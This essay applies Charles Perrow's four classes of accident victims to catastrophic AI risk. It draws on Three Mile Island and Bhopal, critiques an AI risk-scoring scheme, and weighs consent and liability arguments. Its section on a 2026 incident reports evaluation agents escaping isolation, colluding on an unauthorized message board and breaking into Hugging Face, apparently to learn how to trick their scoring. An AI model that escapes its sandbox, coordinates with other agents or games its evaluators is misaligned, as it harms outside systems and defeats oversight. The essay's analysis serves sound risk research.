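# Perrow's four classes of accident victims and who bears catastrophic AI risk

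## Perrow's four classes of accident victims and what he used them for

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the organizational sociologist Charles Perrow sorted the victims of technological accidents into four classes: the people who operate a system, the other people inside it, bystanders, and the unborn. He argued that a society should judge a technology partly by which of these people it could kill. He drew his cases from reactors, chemical plants, ships, dams, aircraft and spacecraft. The same classes can help identify who would suffer if artificial intelligence caused a catastrophe, and who chose to run that risk.

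Perrow came to the study of accidents through the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Two pumps in a cooling circuit stopped. The emergency pumps started, but their flow was blocked by valves that someone had left closed during maintenance two days earlier. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant drain away from the reactor core, while a light on the control panel indicated that it had shut. Dick Piccard (2011), in a review of *Normal Accidents* written for a university course, puts all four failures within the first thirteen seconds. A presidential commission mainly blamed the operators. Perrow replied that "the system caused the accident, not the operators," as quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations* (2019). Any one of the failures would have been easy to handle, but the combination baffled everyone in the control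 room. Perrow called the underlying property interactive complexity, which means that parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned and hard-to-see ways. He used tight coupling to mean that a system has so little slack that a failure in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow held that a system with both properties will sooner or later have such an accident, however well people run it, and he called this a normal accident, or system accident. He wrote that "it is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," using "normal" to mean inevitable, not frequent.

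For Perrow, inevitable accidents were not enough to condemn a technology. An explosion at a Texas City chemical plant in 1969 was a system accident in his sense, but nobody died or was seriously injured. He therefore added a third property, catastrophic potential, which is the capacity to kill hundreds of people at once or to shorten or cripple many more lives. Assessing a system's catastrophic potential requires deciding whose lives count, and he needed the four classes to do that.

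### Who belongs in which class

Perrow defines the four classes of victims on page 67 of the 1984 edition of *Normal Accidents*, and a 1985 review of the book in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* reproduces the passage.

- First-party victims are the operators.
- Second-party victims are people inside the system who do not run it: "non-operating personnel," and users such as a ship's passengers.
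- Third-party victims are bystanders with no part in the system, for instance people on the ground where an airliner comes down.
- Fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations, whom an accident usually reaches through radiation or toxic chemicals.

The airliner and the remark about radiation come from Piccard's summary. Piccard reports that Perrow counted other on-site workers as first-party victims along with those at the controls, but his next entry puts workers who have no control over the system among the second-party victims. Perrow's own usage also varies a little. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he writes of "operators and other potential first-party victims" when discussing the early space program, whose first astronauts operated very little of the spacecraft themselves.

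Control is the better test, since page 67 explicitly lists non-operating personnel. A cleaner or payroll clerk at a chemical plant is a second-party victim because they work on site but don't help run the process. So is a truck driver who dies while making a delivery. These people couldn't have stopped the accident, but they aren't bystanders because they came to the site to work. They also accepted some risk by entering, though Piccard adds that an unemployed person may not feel free to refuse a dangerous job. Bystanders have less choice. He argues that telling them to live somewhere else is no answer, because airports and nuclear plants are fairly close to every large American city.

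The scheme also applies to systems that can't explode. In 2003 CAIDA, an internet research group, restated it for computer networks, with operators, users, outsiders and future people as the four classes.

### The four classes at Bhopal

A chemical plant illustrates all four classes. A few skilled operators usually run it from a central control room, so most accidents can hurt only a few people on site. The potential for catastrophe comes from harm to people outside the plant.

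Early on December 3, 1984, about half a year after Perrow's book appeared, more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. About 100 people were working the late shift, according to History.com's *Explosion kills 2000 at pesticide plant*. Those who ran the process belong to the first class, and everyone else on the shift belongs to the second, as would a visitor or driver on the premises.

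Most of the dead at Bhopal were bystanders. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) gives an estimate of 3,800 immediate deaths, mostly in the slum next to the plant. Estimates of deaths in the first few days run as high as 10,000, and the Indian government reported that the gas had reached more than half a million people.

The Bhopal leak also harmed Perrow's fourth class. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports that about half the women in their first three months of pregnancy miscarried, that the stillbirth rate tripled and that deaths among newborns doubled. McCord, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2023) studied the children who survived in *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure*, using Indian household surveys from 1999 and 2015–16. They compared men born in 1985, most of whom were in the womb during the leak, with older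 and younger men, and men within 100 kilometers of Bhopal with men farther away. The men born near Bhopal in 1985 reported cancer about eight times as often as the other groups. They were also more likely to be out of work because of a disability, and had about two years less schooling.

Those figures call for caution because only 17 of the 7,031 men in the cancer analysis reported having the disease, so the result depends on a few cases. The schooling gap also disappears when the comparison includes only men living well inside the 100 kilometers, where one would expect it to be widest. It is much easier to believe that the gas harmed children in the womb than to trust any particular multiple. Men conceived after the leak showed no excess of cancer, so the Bhopal evidence on fourth-party victims so far concerns fetuses, not later generations.

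Bhopal illustrates Perrow's classes of victims better than his theory of system accidents. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), he argued that it was not truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had all made large, avoidable mistakes. Broughton's account supports him. The scrubber that should have neutralized escaping gas had been off for three weeks, the flare system had been out of action for three months, and the storage tank's refrigeration unit had no coolant because the plant was using it elsewhere.

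### What changes from the operators to the unborn

Perrow wrote that as one moves through the classes from operators toward future generations, the number of people involved "rises geometrically," the risky activity is "less well compensated," and the risks are "increasingly unknown."

The numbers at Bhopal fit the pattern, with about 100 people on shift and half a million in the path of the gas. Perrow used "geometrically" figuratively, and he said only that the pattern holds generally. An airliner crash in open country is an exception, because it kills the passengers and hardly anyone else.

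Perrow seems to use "compensation" to mean what people get for running a risk before anything has gone wrong. An operator gets a wage and a passenger gets a journey. A neighbor may get nothing unless the plant brings work to the district, and nobody can pay a person who does not exist yet. At Bhopal, damages paid after the accident did little to make up for this lack of compensation. Union Carbide settled for $470 million, a sum based partly on the disputed claim that only 3,000 people had died. Broughton puts the average payment to a bereaved family at $2,200. The company's shares rose 7 percent when the settlement became public. McCord and colleagues point out that harm to children in the womb can take years to appear, and by then it may be left out of the legal assessment of damages.

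The city's hospitals did not know exactly which gas they were dealing with or what it would do. Twenty years later, by Broughton's account, the company had still not said what was in the cloud. It took even longer for anyone to estimate the harm to people who were in the womb that night.

All three trends concern the people an accident could harm, and actual deaths may follow a very different pattern. Piccard notes that, as far as anyone knows, accidents at American nuclear plants have had very few victims, all of them first-party. Perrow did not regard this as a defense of nuclear power, because he defined the problem as one of "potential consequences, not observed ones."

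### From victims to verdicts

Late in the book Perrow ranks technologies by catastrophic potential, and the classes determine whose deaths he counts. He leaves out first-party victims. He treats more than 100 deaths among second-party victims, who are mostly passengers, as a catastrophe, and says that raising the threshold to 200 would not change the analysis. He ranks the threats to bystanders and future generations without setting a threshold. Nuclear power plants, nuclear weapons and accidents with recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists splice from one organism into another) rank worst. Chemical plants and ships with toxic or explosive cargo rank somewhat lower, with deaths that he expected to run "in the hundreds, normally, rather than the thousands or millions."

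Perrow dropped the operators because most work on safety already dealt with them, "rightly enough" in his view, and because he thought their risk was easier to justify. The 2001 article ranks the risks morally: those to operators may be bearable, those to users and bystanders less so, and those to future generations least of all.

Leaving out operators has odd results, though. Suppose that everyone on the late shift at Bhopal had died and the wind had carried the gas away from the city. By Perrow's method that would not have been a catastrophe, because the operators would not count and the others on a shift of 100 could not bring the toll above his threshold of 100. At a plant with several hundred people on site, the classification of an accident could depend on whether one calls the maintenance crew operators.

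His ranking also put chemical plants too low, as Bhopal showed within months. The deadliest explosion he cites from the industry, at an I.G. Farben works in Germany in 1921, killed 550 people, and he seems to have extrapolated his figure of "hundreds" from that record. This is a strange mistake, because he wanted to judge technologies by their potential for harm rather than their past accidents.

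Perrow bases his policy recommendations on both catastrophic potential and the cost of alternatives. He draws a chart with net catastrophic potential on the horizontal axis, covering both system accidents and ordinary accidents in which components fail in a foreseeable sequence. The vertical axis shows the cost of alternatives, and curves divide the chart into three regions. He would abandon technologies with high catastrophic potential and cheap alternatives, and he puts nuclear power and nuclear weapons in this region. He would restrict technologies in the surrounding band, including DNA research and some marine transport, because society could hardly do without them or because they promise enough to justify some danger. He would tolerate and improve everything else, including chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and highway safety.

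The victims' identity affects where Perrow places a technology but doesn't decide it alone. DNA research shares the top rank for harm to bystanders and the unborn, yet he doesn't call for abandoning it, because its benefits would be hard to get any other way. Mining regularly kills people, but most of them are miners, and Perrow has already left out operators. This is probably part of why mining falls well within the tolerated group.

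### Objections

The Columbia reviewer thought the book was important but found its method of judgment much weaker than its account of how systems fail. The reviewer called "catastrophic potential" a euphemism for what is essentially a body count, and found the term awkward coming from an author so indignant about people who put a dollar value on life.

The experts Perrow criticized compared nuclear power with coal by adding up the deaths per megawatt to date. He would look at how many people a rare disaster could kill, whether the dead would be one another's families and neighbors, and whether land might stay contaminated for generations. Piccard compares fifty deaths in traffic accidents across a state over a holiday weekend with fifty deaths in a town of 100 downwind of a nuclear plant. A standard calculation treats the two as equal, although in the second case a community has ceased to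 exist. Perrow also complained that risk assessors ignore how risk falls on different social classes. Surveys he discusses suggest that the public, too, cares about more than the total number of deaths.

Still, a threshold of 100 deaths is a count, and the four classes add a rule about whose deaths to include. The reviewer could have pressed harder on that rule. Perrow's ranking gives operators' deaths zero weight and everyone else's some weight above zero, but it doesn't specify how to weigh a passenger's death against a bystander's, or a bystander's against that of someone born fifty years from now. The ranking survives this gap because his extreme cases are so extreme. A reactor accident that could kill very large numbers of bystanders outranks a ferry sinking whatever weights are used. For technologies closer together, the classes help identify which questions to ask but aren't enough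 to answer them.

The complaint about pollution by the reviewer, Piccard, is more serious. Perrow sets aside "run of the mill pollution" because his subject is accidents, and a smokestack that emits what its designers expected has not had one. That definition is fair, but it causes problems when he compares technologies. He recommends solar power and "safe coal-fired plants" as alternatives to nuclear power because they have no catastrophic potential. Piccard observes that the definition excludes the main harms of burning fossil fuels, greenhouse gases and toxic combustion products, since they are diffuse and happen by design. Those harms fall on bystanders and people not yet born, the classes Perrow most wanted to protect. Leaving them out makes coal look like a less harmful substitute than it is, and so strengthens the case for placing nuclear power among the technologies to be abandoned.

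Bhopal has the same problem on a smaller scale. Broughton reports that the abandoned site still leaks toxic chemicals and heavy metals into the groundwater. Children who drink that water today were born after the 1984 gas release and seem to be clear fourth-party victims. But the leak comes from a failure to clean up the site, not from the gas release, so it may not count on Perrow's terms.

The reviewer also found Perrow's economics vague and superficial. Perrow concedes that giving up nuclear power would cause "serious" dislocation but says that this might be better than an accident that contaminates a populated area. He estimates neither and admits that his balancing is "impressionistic." He defends it by arguing that the usual arithmetic counts the wrong things. If American firms argued, for example, that looser safety rules would help them beat Japanese firms to market in genetic engineering,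 he would reply that the public gets the same benefits whichever country's firms sell the products. Investors bear the loss from strict rules, whereas an accident harms everyone. This is a good argument about who should pay for caution, but it doesn't establish where a given technology belongs on the vertical axis, and half of each verdict depends on that placement.

### Why catastrophes are rare

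Other scholars have disputed that these accidents are inevitable. High reliability theory holds that organizations can keep dangerous systems safe through training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level. *High reliability organizations* notes that the engineer Nancy Leveson studies the same features of systems as Perrow but is more confident about managing them. Perrow kept to his view on this point, citing the political scientist Scott Sagan, who had tested both theories on near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found high reliability theory inadequate.

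He did concede a different point in 2001, writing that hundreds of chemical plants had operated for decades with the potential for a Bhopal, but there had been only one. The American government had counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. Perrow concluded that it is very hard to have a catastrophe, because so many things have to go wrong together. A catastrophe requires a large volume of toxic or explosive material, and a spark or the right wind. People must be living close by in houses that let the gas in, with no warning and no idea what the substance is, and the plant's emergency response must fail as well. Without any one of these, the accident may stay small. When the chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded in 1974, it wrecked the works and part of the nearby town, but 28 people died rather than hundreds, because it was a Saturday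 and most of the townspeople had gone shopping.

Most of the conditions on that list concern the bystanders: where they live, what their walls are made of, whether anyone warns them, and whether they happen to be out. Inspecting the plant would not reveal these conditions. They make disaster less likely at any single plant, which counts against Perrow's gloomier passages, but this protection is largely luck, and the neighbors have little control over it. Perrow also wrote that the difficulty of killing hundreds or thousands at once may be an important reason why elites keep building risky systems.

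## A scoring scheme that applies the four classes to AI systems

Perrow applied his four classes to whole industries, using judgments he called impressionistic. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) tried to turn the classes into a score that an engineer could work out for a single AI system before anything went wrong. This was an early attempt, made when the language model GPT-3 was a recent advance, and they thought that no existing AI system posed an existential threat.

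Williams and Yampolskiy adapted their table of victims from a 2009 *Human Relations* article by Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, which tried to settle the dispute between Perrow and the high reliability theorists. By their account, the article argued that both sides had neglected time. A well-run organization begins with sound procedures and trained staff, and high reliability theory describes this period well. Then people find quicker ways to do their jobs, and daily practice drifts away from the written rules. The drift may do no harm for years. But if an emergency requires the close coordination that the designers had assumed, the staff can no longer manage it, and they have the kind of accident Perrow described. Shrivastava and colleagues added that inevitability is "immaterial for practical purposes" when the accident is likely to take longer to arrive than the system will last. That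 is a fair reply to Perrow, since an accident expected to take 3,000 years is unlikely to happen at a plant that will close in 30.

### How the scoring works

The analyst first lists the AI's targets, the things its output can affect. In a chemical plant, an AI's output might move a valve, which changes the flow of a fluid and then a reaction downstream. Any of these can be a target. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend choosing targets of very different sizes, because an analyst who looks only at the valve may overlook the reaction.

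For each target, the analyst estimates the maximum damage by imagining that a hostile person has taken control of it. Coupling and complexity, Perrow's two properties, then give the risk of a system accident. To find out who might get hurt, the analyst needs two more ratings:

- Energy level is the amount of energy that the system uses or produces. Computers and household appliances are low, transport and small factories are medium, and nuclear power, space travel and some chemical plants are high.
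- Knowledge gap is how far the use of a technology has outrun people's understanding of it. A mature technology with properly trained operators has a low gap. A technology that goes into production while it is still experimental has a high one.

Together the two ratings pick out one cell of this table:

| Energy level | Low knowledge gap | Medium knowledge gap | High knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
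| High | H3 | H3 | C4 |
| Medium | M3 | M3 | H4 |
| Low | L2 | L2 | M4 |

The letter in a score stands for low, medium, high or catastrophic damage. The number is the class of victim, from 1 for operators to 4 for future generations, and seems to mark the most distant class an accident could reach. A score of M4 would then mean medium damage that might extend to people not yet born.

The low and medium columns are identical, so the knowledge gap affects the score only when the analyst rates it high. A high rating always extends the score to future generations and raises the damage by one letter. This makes some sense, because people who don't understand a technology can't say how far its effects will spread. Perrow's point was that more distant victims face less well-known risks. The table applies this in reverse, using ignorance to predict who the victims will be.

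Williams and Yampolskiy add a rule to the scores that an ethics committee is "absolutely necessary for continued operation" if an AI system could do significant damage to third or fourth parties. Their reason is close to Perrow's, that bystanders and future people can't move away from the risk and may not know about it.

The rule is much weaker than what Perrow proposed, though. He wanted society to abandon some technologies, while a committee can approve anything. Williams and Yampolskiy don't define "significant," or say who should sit on the committee or what it should refuse, so a company could comply by appointing five of its own managers.

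### Three examples

Williams and Yampolskiy try the method on a robot vacuum cleaner, on the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and on Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after people manipulated it into posting hate speech.

| System | Target | Energy | Knowledge gap | Maximum damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba | Movement around the home | Low | Low | $200 | L2 |
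| Roomba | Cleanliness of the floor | Low | Low | $0 | L2 |
| HAL-9000 | Life support | Low | Low | $10 billion and four lives | L2 |
| HAL-9000 | Navigation | Medium | Low | $10 billion and four lives | M3 |
| HAL-9000 | Social interactions with the crew | Low | High | $5 billion | M4 |
| Tay | Writing tweets | Low | Medium | Loss of reputation | L2 |

The Roomba scores look sensible, although the scorers underestimated the possible damage. They acknowledge in a footnote that a similar robot got tangled in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and that paramedics had to free her. The victim class of 2 was still right, since she was presumably a user.

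HAL's scores are much harder to accept. The row for control of the air supply lists the loss of four lives but rates the damage "low", while conversation with the crew gets a higher letter and a number that extends to future generations. In the film, HAL kills the hibernating astronauts by shutting off their life support. The navigation score implies a danger to bystanders, but there are no bystanders on the way to Jupiter. It also depends on a medium energy rating, although the same paper lists space travel as high.

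Tay's score of L2 conflicts with the discussion of the case, which calls the damage potential high. The maximum damage listed for Tay is a loss of reputation, which falls on Microsoft. The listing leaves out the people the tweets insulted, many of whom had probably never interacted with the chatbot and so would be bystanders. Williams and Yampolskiy rated Tay's knowledge gap medium because companies had deployed large chatbots only a few times. If they had rated it high, the score would have been M4.

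### Why the scores go wrong

The contradictions arise because the damage letter depends only on energy and the knowledge gap, and ignores the analyst's estimate of maximum damage, which includes lives lost. Williams and Yampolskiy could answer that the maximum assumes malice and that accidents nearly always do much less harm. That is true of the Roomba, but astronauts without air die whether or not anyone intended it. They could also point to a separate rule, which calls for human oversight and conventional safeguards wherever the maximum damage is high. That rule would cover HAL's control of life support, but it relies on the maximum damage, so the score for victims adds only a misleading "low."

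The table has no score for a machine that endangers only its operator. According to a chart caption in the paper, damage from the safest systems stays with first parties, but the corresponding cells of the table contain a 2. If the number marks the most distant victim, a 2 at least includes operators. Williams and Yampolskiy mention robotic welders, which need several layers of protection for their operators. Rated as part of a small factory, a welder would score M3, which means bystanders are at risk. Perrow also left operators out of his ranking.

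The scheme protects users less well. Perrow counted the deaths of users, and the paper first follows him by including users among second parties. But in its ethics rule, it describes first and second parties as workers and operators in the same facility as the AI, and treats harm to them as "internal to the business." A Roomba's owner doesn't work for the manufacturer, and Tay's followers didn't work for Microsoft. The slip matters because any consumer software without a high knowledge gap scores L2 and so escapes the rule.

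The more serious problem is that energy is a poor guide to the danger from anything that can spread or copy itself. It works reasonably well for a reactor or an explosives factory, where the release of energy does much of the harm. But recombinant DNA research, which Perrow put in his top rank for danger, uses little energy, so it would score M4, or moderate damage, even with a high knowledge gap. Software has the same problem and is far more widely used.

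### Scoring the Hugging Face break-in

A real case from July 2026 is a better test than HAL. OpenAI was internally evaluating how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

The evaluation organization METR and a researcher from Redwood Research later examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had shared an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks they could not complete honestly, and they seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked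 so that they could trick it. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, so the finding about motive is less certain than the number of agents involved.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents' attempt to cheat was pointless, because the company's scoring program did not run the check they were trying to get around. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot."

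The agents compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. At Hugging Face, they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. They also took over an application run by a customer of another cloud company, Modal. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents were responsible, reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The company advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

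OpenAI's evaluation staff were the operators here. Hugging Face, the Modal customer and the owners of the four accounts were bystanders, since they had no part in the test.

Williams and Yampolskiy give computers as an example of low energy, which puts the break-in in the bottom row of their table. The worst score in that row is M4, so damage to computer systems can never rate above moderate, however many systems fail. The score within the row depends on how the analyst rates the knowledge gap. A low or medium rating gives L2, which excludes all outsiders from the assessment and requires no ethics committee on their account. A high rating gives M4, which counts future generations as well as bystanders. The break-in harmed outsiders but, as far as anyone has reported, no future people, so it should get a 3, which isn't available in the bottom row.

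It is also unclear which rating is correct. OpenAI plainly did not understand what its agents would do. It says that one of its teams noticed message-board activity in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what that activity meant. This suggests a high gap. However, the gap compares understanding with the scale of use, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. An analyst could honestly have called its use small and the gap medium. The analyst might well work for the developer, and would then have a reason to prefer the rating that leaves outsiders out.

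Defenders of the method can reply that the analyst should rate the system the AI can reach, not the hardware it runs on. Williams and Yampolskiy say that an AI is a component of a larger system, and they discuss a part that controls cooling at a nuclear plant. One person might think its worst failure would lose a day of production, while another, who notices that the backup and the containment could also fail, might think of harm to millions. An AI that controlled that part would rightly get a high energy rating.

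I think this defence is right about reactors but doesn't justify the score for the break-in, because Hugging Face's servers are also computers. It also requires the analyst to know in advance what the AI can reach. Before July, an analyst would have listed the test environment and perhaps a few internal systems as targets of OpenAI's evaluation, but not Hugging Face, because the isolation was meant to keep the agents away from such places. The analyst could instead list everything connected to the internet, including power stations, but then nearly every capable agent would get a high energy rating and the scores would no longer distinguish between them.

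Another part of the framework handles this case much better. Williams and Yampolskiy also grade the AI itself from 0 to 3 on four properties, including escape potential. Level 2 covers an agent that deliberately tries to hack its environment, and level 3 covers one that can break through most security measures. For any system that may reach level 3, they call for an air gap (no connection to outside networks), an ethics board, and advice from AI safety experts. OpenAI's agents were at least at level 2. An effective air gap would have kept them out of Hugging Face, so this 2021 advice was sound.

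The escape grade has no effect on the victim score. An obvious repair would be to add outside systems to the list of targets whenever an agent reaches level 2. For software, the scheme could also replace energy with a measure of how many people depend on the systems the agent can reach. Bystanders would then count because of what an agent could do to them, and the score would depend less on the analyst's opinion of how well people understand the technology.

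### Other uses of Perrow in writing on AI

Other papers have drawn on Perrow in different ways. *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (Maas, 2018) borrows his term for its title. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) cites Maas's paper as an earlier attempt to apply Perrow's framework, and for the danger that companies racing to deploy AI will neglect testing.

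Bianchi and colleagues start from Perrow's two properties, complexity and coupling. They judged AI models to be highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, and expected coupling to tighten as developers connected models to one another and to cars or credit cards. They add two more properties: availability, since almost anyone can run a model while few can build a reactor, and incompleteness, since developers release models that work only up to a certain level of accuracy. Their examples include a man in India who starved after an automated system denied him food rations, and another man who got into trouble with the police when translation software turned "good morning" into "attack them." Neither man ran the system that harmed him, but Bianchi and colleagues don't sort victims into classes. They also rule out abandoning AI, so they have less use for Perrow's classes, which helped him decide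 which technologies to give up.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) focuses on organizations. Barkett and colleagues cite Perrow on Three Mile Island, but their main idea comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. The idea is that people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions the breach becomes the norm. This is close to the drift that Shrivastava and colleagues described. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are prone to it because they work under commercial pressure, treat past success as proof of safety, keep safety information away from decision-makers, and largely check their own work. They cite the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical, but concede that the evidence so far would also fit companies that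 are learning from experience.

They don't use victim classes in their argument either. They warn that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or even to understand well enough to prevent the next one, but they don't discuss who would be harmed.

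## Operators, users and bystanders: who accepts AI risk and who has it imposed

Living people are harder to sort into Perrow's first three classes for AI than for a chemical plant, because a plant has a physical boundary. A company may train a model in San Francisco, a hospital abroad may rely on it, and an agent that escapes from a test can reach computers whose owners have never dealt with the company or the hospital. Perrow did not classify the people around an AI system, but his test of who controls the system is still a workable way to sort them.

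### Sorting the living

By that test, the operators are the researchers and engineers who train, test and release models, and the executives who direct them. Executives count because they decide what an AI company builds and how fast, and because the worst AI accidents could reach them wherever they are. They are still an odd fit, since the head of a chemical company seldom works near the tanks. The company's recruiters and accountants are second-party victims. So are the people who use the models and the firms that build products on them, because they don't control how the developer trains a model. Everyone else is a bystander.

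Operators know the most about the danger, and some of them find it alarming. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026). The political scientist Ian Bremmer wondered how Coxon could be so sure after six weeks in his latest job. But Franzen reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. The researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). These are personal judgments, and Franzen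 is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

Outsiders have less information about the risk. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Operators are also well paid, and they can refuse the work by resigning, as Coxon did. But while a miner who quits is safe from the next cave-in, Coxon gave up his salary and still faced the risk of extinction, now as a bystander (Perrow's third class) rather than an operator (the first).

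Users get a service they want, or at least one their employer wants. They can usually stop using it, although this may be difficult for an office worker whose firm has rebuilt its procedures around a model. They often know little about the risks they are accepting. CAIDA made this point about the internet in 2003, calling it a passive risk for most people: their safety is out of their hands, somebody else is generally profiting, and many don't realize they are taking a risk.

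Bystanders may gain from cheaper goods or new medicines, but nobody has promised them these benefits. They know about the risk only from the news. They can vote or protest, but they can't individually opt out of the risk.

The border between users and bystanders is the hardest to draw. A woman may never have opened a chatbot, yet her bank uses AI to detect fraud and her hospital uses it to read scans. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, call people in her position "prediction-recipients," because the output directly affects them even though they don't use the system. If the fraud software wrongly freezes her account, she seems to be a second-party victim, since she is a customer of the bank whose system failed. If an AI agent escapes its developer's control and shuts down the bank's network, she is a bystander to the developer's accident. Her class therefore depends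 on which system fails. She could change banks, but that would do little to reduce her risk if they all buy from the same few AI companies.

### Why choice matters

Perrow's evidence that the public cares about more than death totals came from surveys by the group Decision Research and colleagues at Clark University, in which people rated 30 activities on a list of traits. According to Piccard, the traits were whether the risk was voluntary, controllable, familiar, dreaded, certain to be fatal, catastrophic, quick to show itself, known to science and known to the people exposed to it. Experts and the public largely agreed about which activities had which traits but disagreed about how risky each activity was overall. The experts' answers tracked the death statistics, while the public gave more weight to uncertainty, catastrophe and harm to future generations.

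For a bystander, catastrophic AI risk has nearly all the traits that worried the public. It is involuntary, unfamiliar, poorly understood and potentially fatal to enormous numbers of people. The experts also have no death count to track, because such an accident has never happened. This may be why the old division between calm experts and frightened laypeople fits AI poorly. Some of the most frightening estimates come from people who build the technology.

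The survey doesn't show that the public was right, though. Perrow even argued that society should avoid a technology that people fear mistakenly, because the fear itself is real. By that rule, a large enough panic could block any invention. A better reason to care about choice is that someone who accepts a risk can compare it with what she stands to gain. Someone who chooses for her may count the gains without considering what she could lose.

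### The case against the developers

The legal scholar George Fletcher turned this thought into a test of who should pay for accidents. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), he argued that victims have a right to compensation for harm from a nonreciprocal risk, meaning one "greater in degree and different in order" from any they impose in return. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so one pilot owes the other for a collision only if he flew carelessly. People on the ground pose no danger to planes overhead, so if a plane crashes into a house, the plane's owner should pay for the damage even if the pilot flew carefully.

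Lior (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Liability, Nonreciprocal Risks and Network Theory*, applied the test to AI. She argues that AI systems act faster and more repetitively than people, and on many platforms at once, and that this level of activity creates excessive risk even when the developer takes proper care. Under negligence law, courts mainly consider how careful someone was and give little weight to how much of the activity they did. She therefore favors strict liability, under which the responsible party pays without proof of carelessness. She developed the case at length in *The AI Accident Network* (Lior, 2021).

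Fletcher's test clearly separates the classes when applied to catastrophic risk. Rival AI companies are like the two planes, because they endanger each other's staff about equally. A farmer in Kenya is like someone under the flight path, exposed to the danger without putting the companies at similar risk.

Lior acknowledges the complaint that the reciprocity test is subjective, since the result depends on which activities one compares. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability for all AI harms because AI activities differ too much, with an AI-enabled treadmill among the milder examples. That is a good objection to a blanket rule, but it hardly protects developers of the most dangerous systems from strict liability. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral basis for the test at all. He thinks it matters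 more which side could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. Both considerations seem to favor bystanders anyway, since a developer can avoid the risk by not building the system and expects to profit from it.

More importantly, someone can owe compensation without having done wrong. Fletcher's typical strict liability cases involve reasonable risks that a court would not forbid. In one, from 1910, a captain kept his ship tied to a dock through a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 worth of damage to the dock. The court thought he was right to stay but still made his company pay. If AI development is like that, companies may go ahead as long as they pay for the damage they cause. That permission depends on their being able to pay, which they couldn't do after a large enough catastrophe.

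Douglas and colleagues ask who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it, so their complaint can apply before anyone has been hurt. Where one party decides and benefits while another is exposed, they see a moral hazard, since the decision-maker doesn't suffer when things go wrong. They also draw on the idea of domination, meaning power over others that no effective rule limits. In their example, a robotaxi passenger depends on the developer but chose to get in, and the developer is accountable to her. Pedestrians and other drivers made no such choice. They can't keep the car off their roads except by campaigning to make robotaxis illegal, and they have no say in how it drives beyond traffic law.

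Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the argument about extinction more bluntly in February 2026, when he said that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" and called this a dereliction of duty (Fortune 2026). People who play Russian roulette normally choose to take the risk, but in Russell's comparison the companies impose it on others.

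### Replies to the consent argument

The obvious reply is that everybody puts everybody else at risk. Waisman (2025), in *At Risk with No Benefit*, notes that several philosophers now recognize a right not to be exposed to danger by others, but that an absolute version would forbid driving and heating a house. Nobody could do anything if they first needed permission from eight billion people. The right must therefore have exceptions, and the dispute is about what they are.

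Waisman considers several grounds for overriding it. One is reciprocity. Drivers endanger one another, but each is better off for being allowed to drive. He thinks this seldom excuses companies, because the people near a power plant have no matching right to poison its owners. Another ground is that the person at risk also benefits. Arsenic in drinking water may carry a cancer risk of about 1 in 100,000, but a sensible customer would accept that to have clean water. A company could make the same argument about AI if bystanders will share in its cures and wealth.

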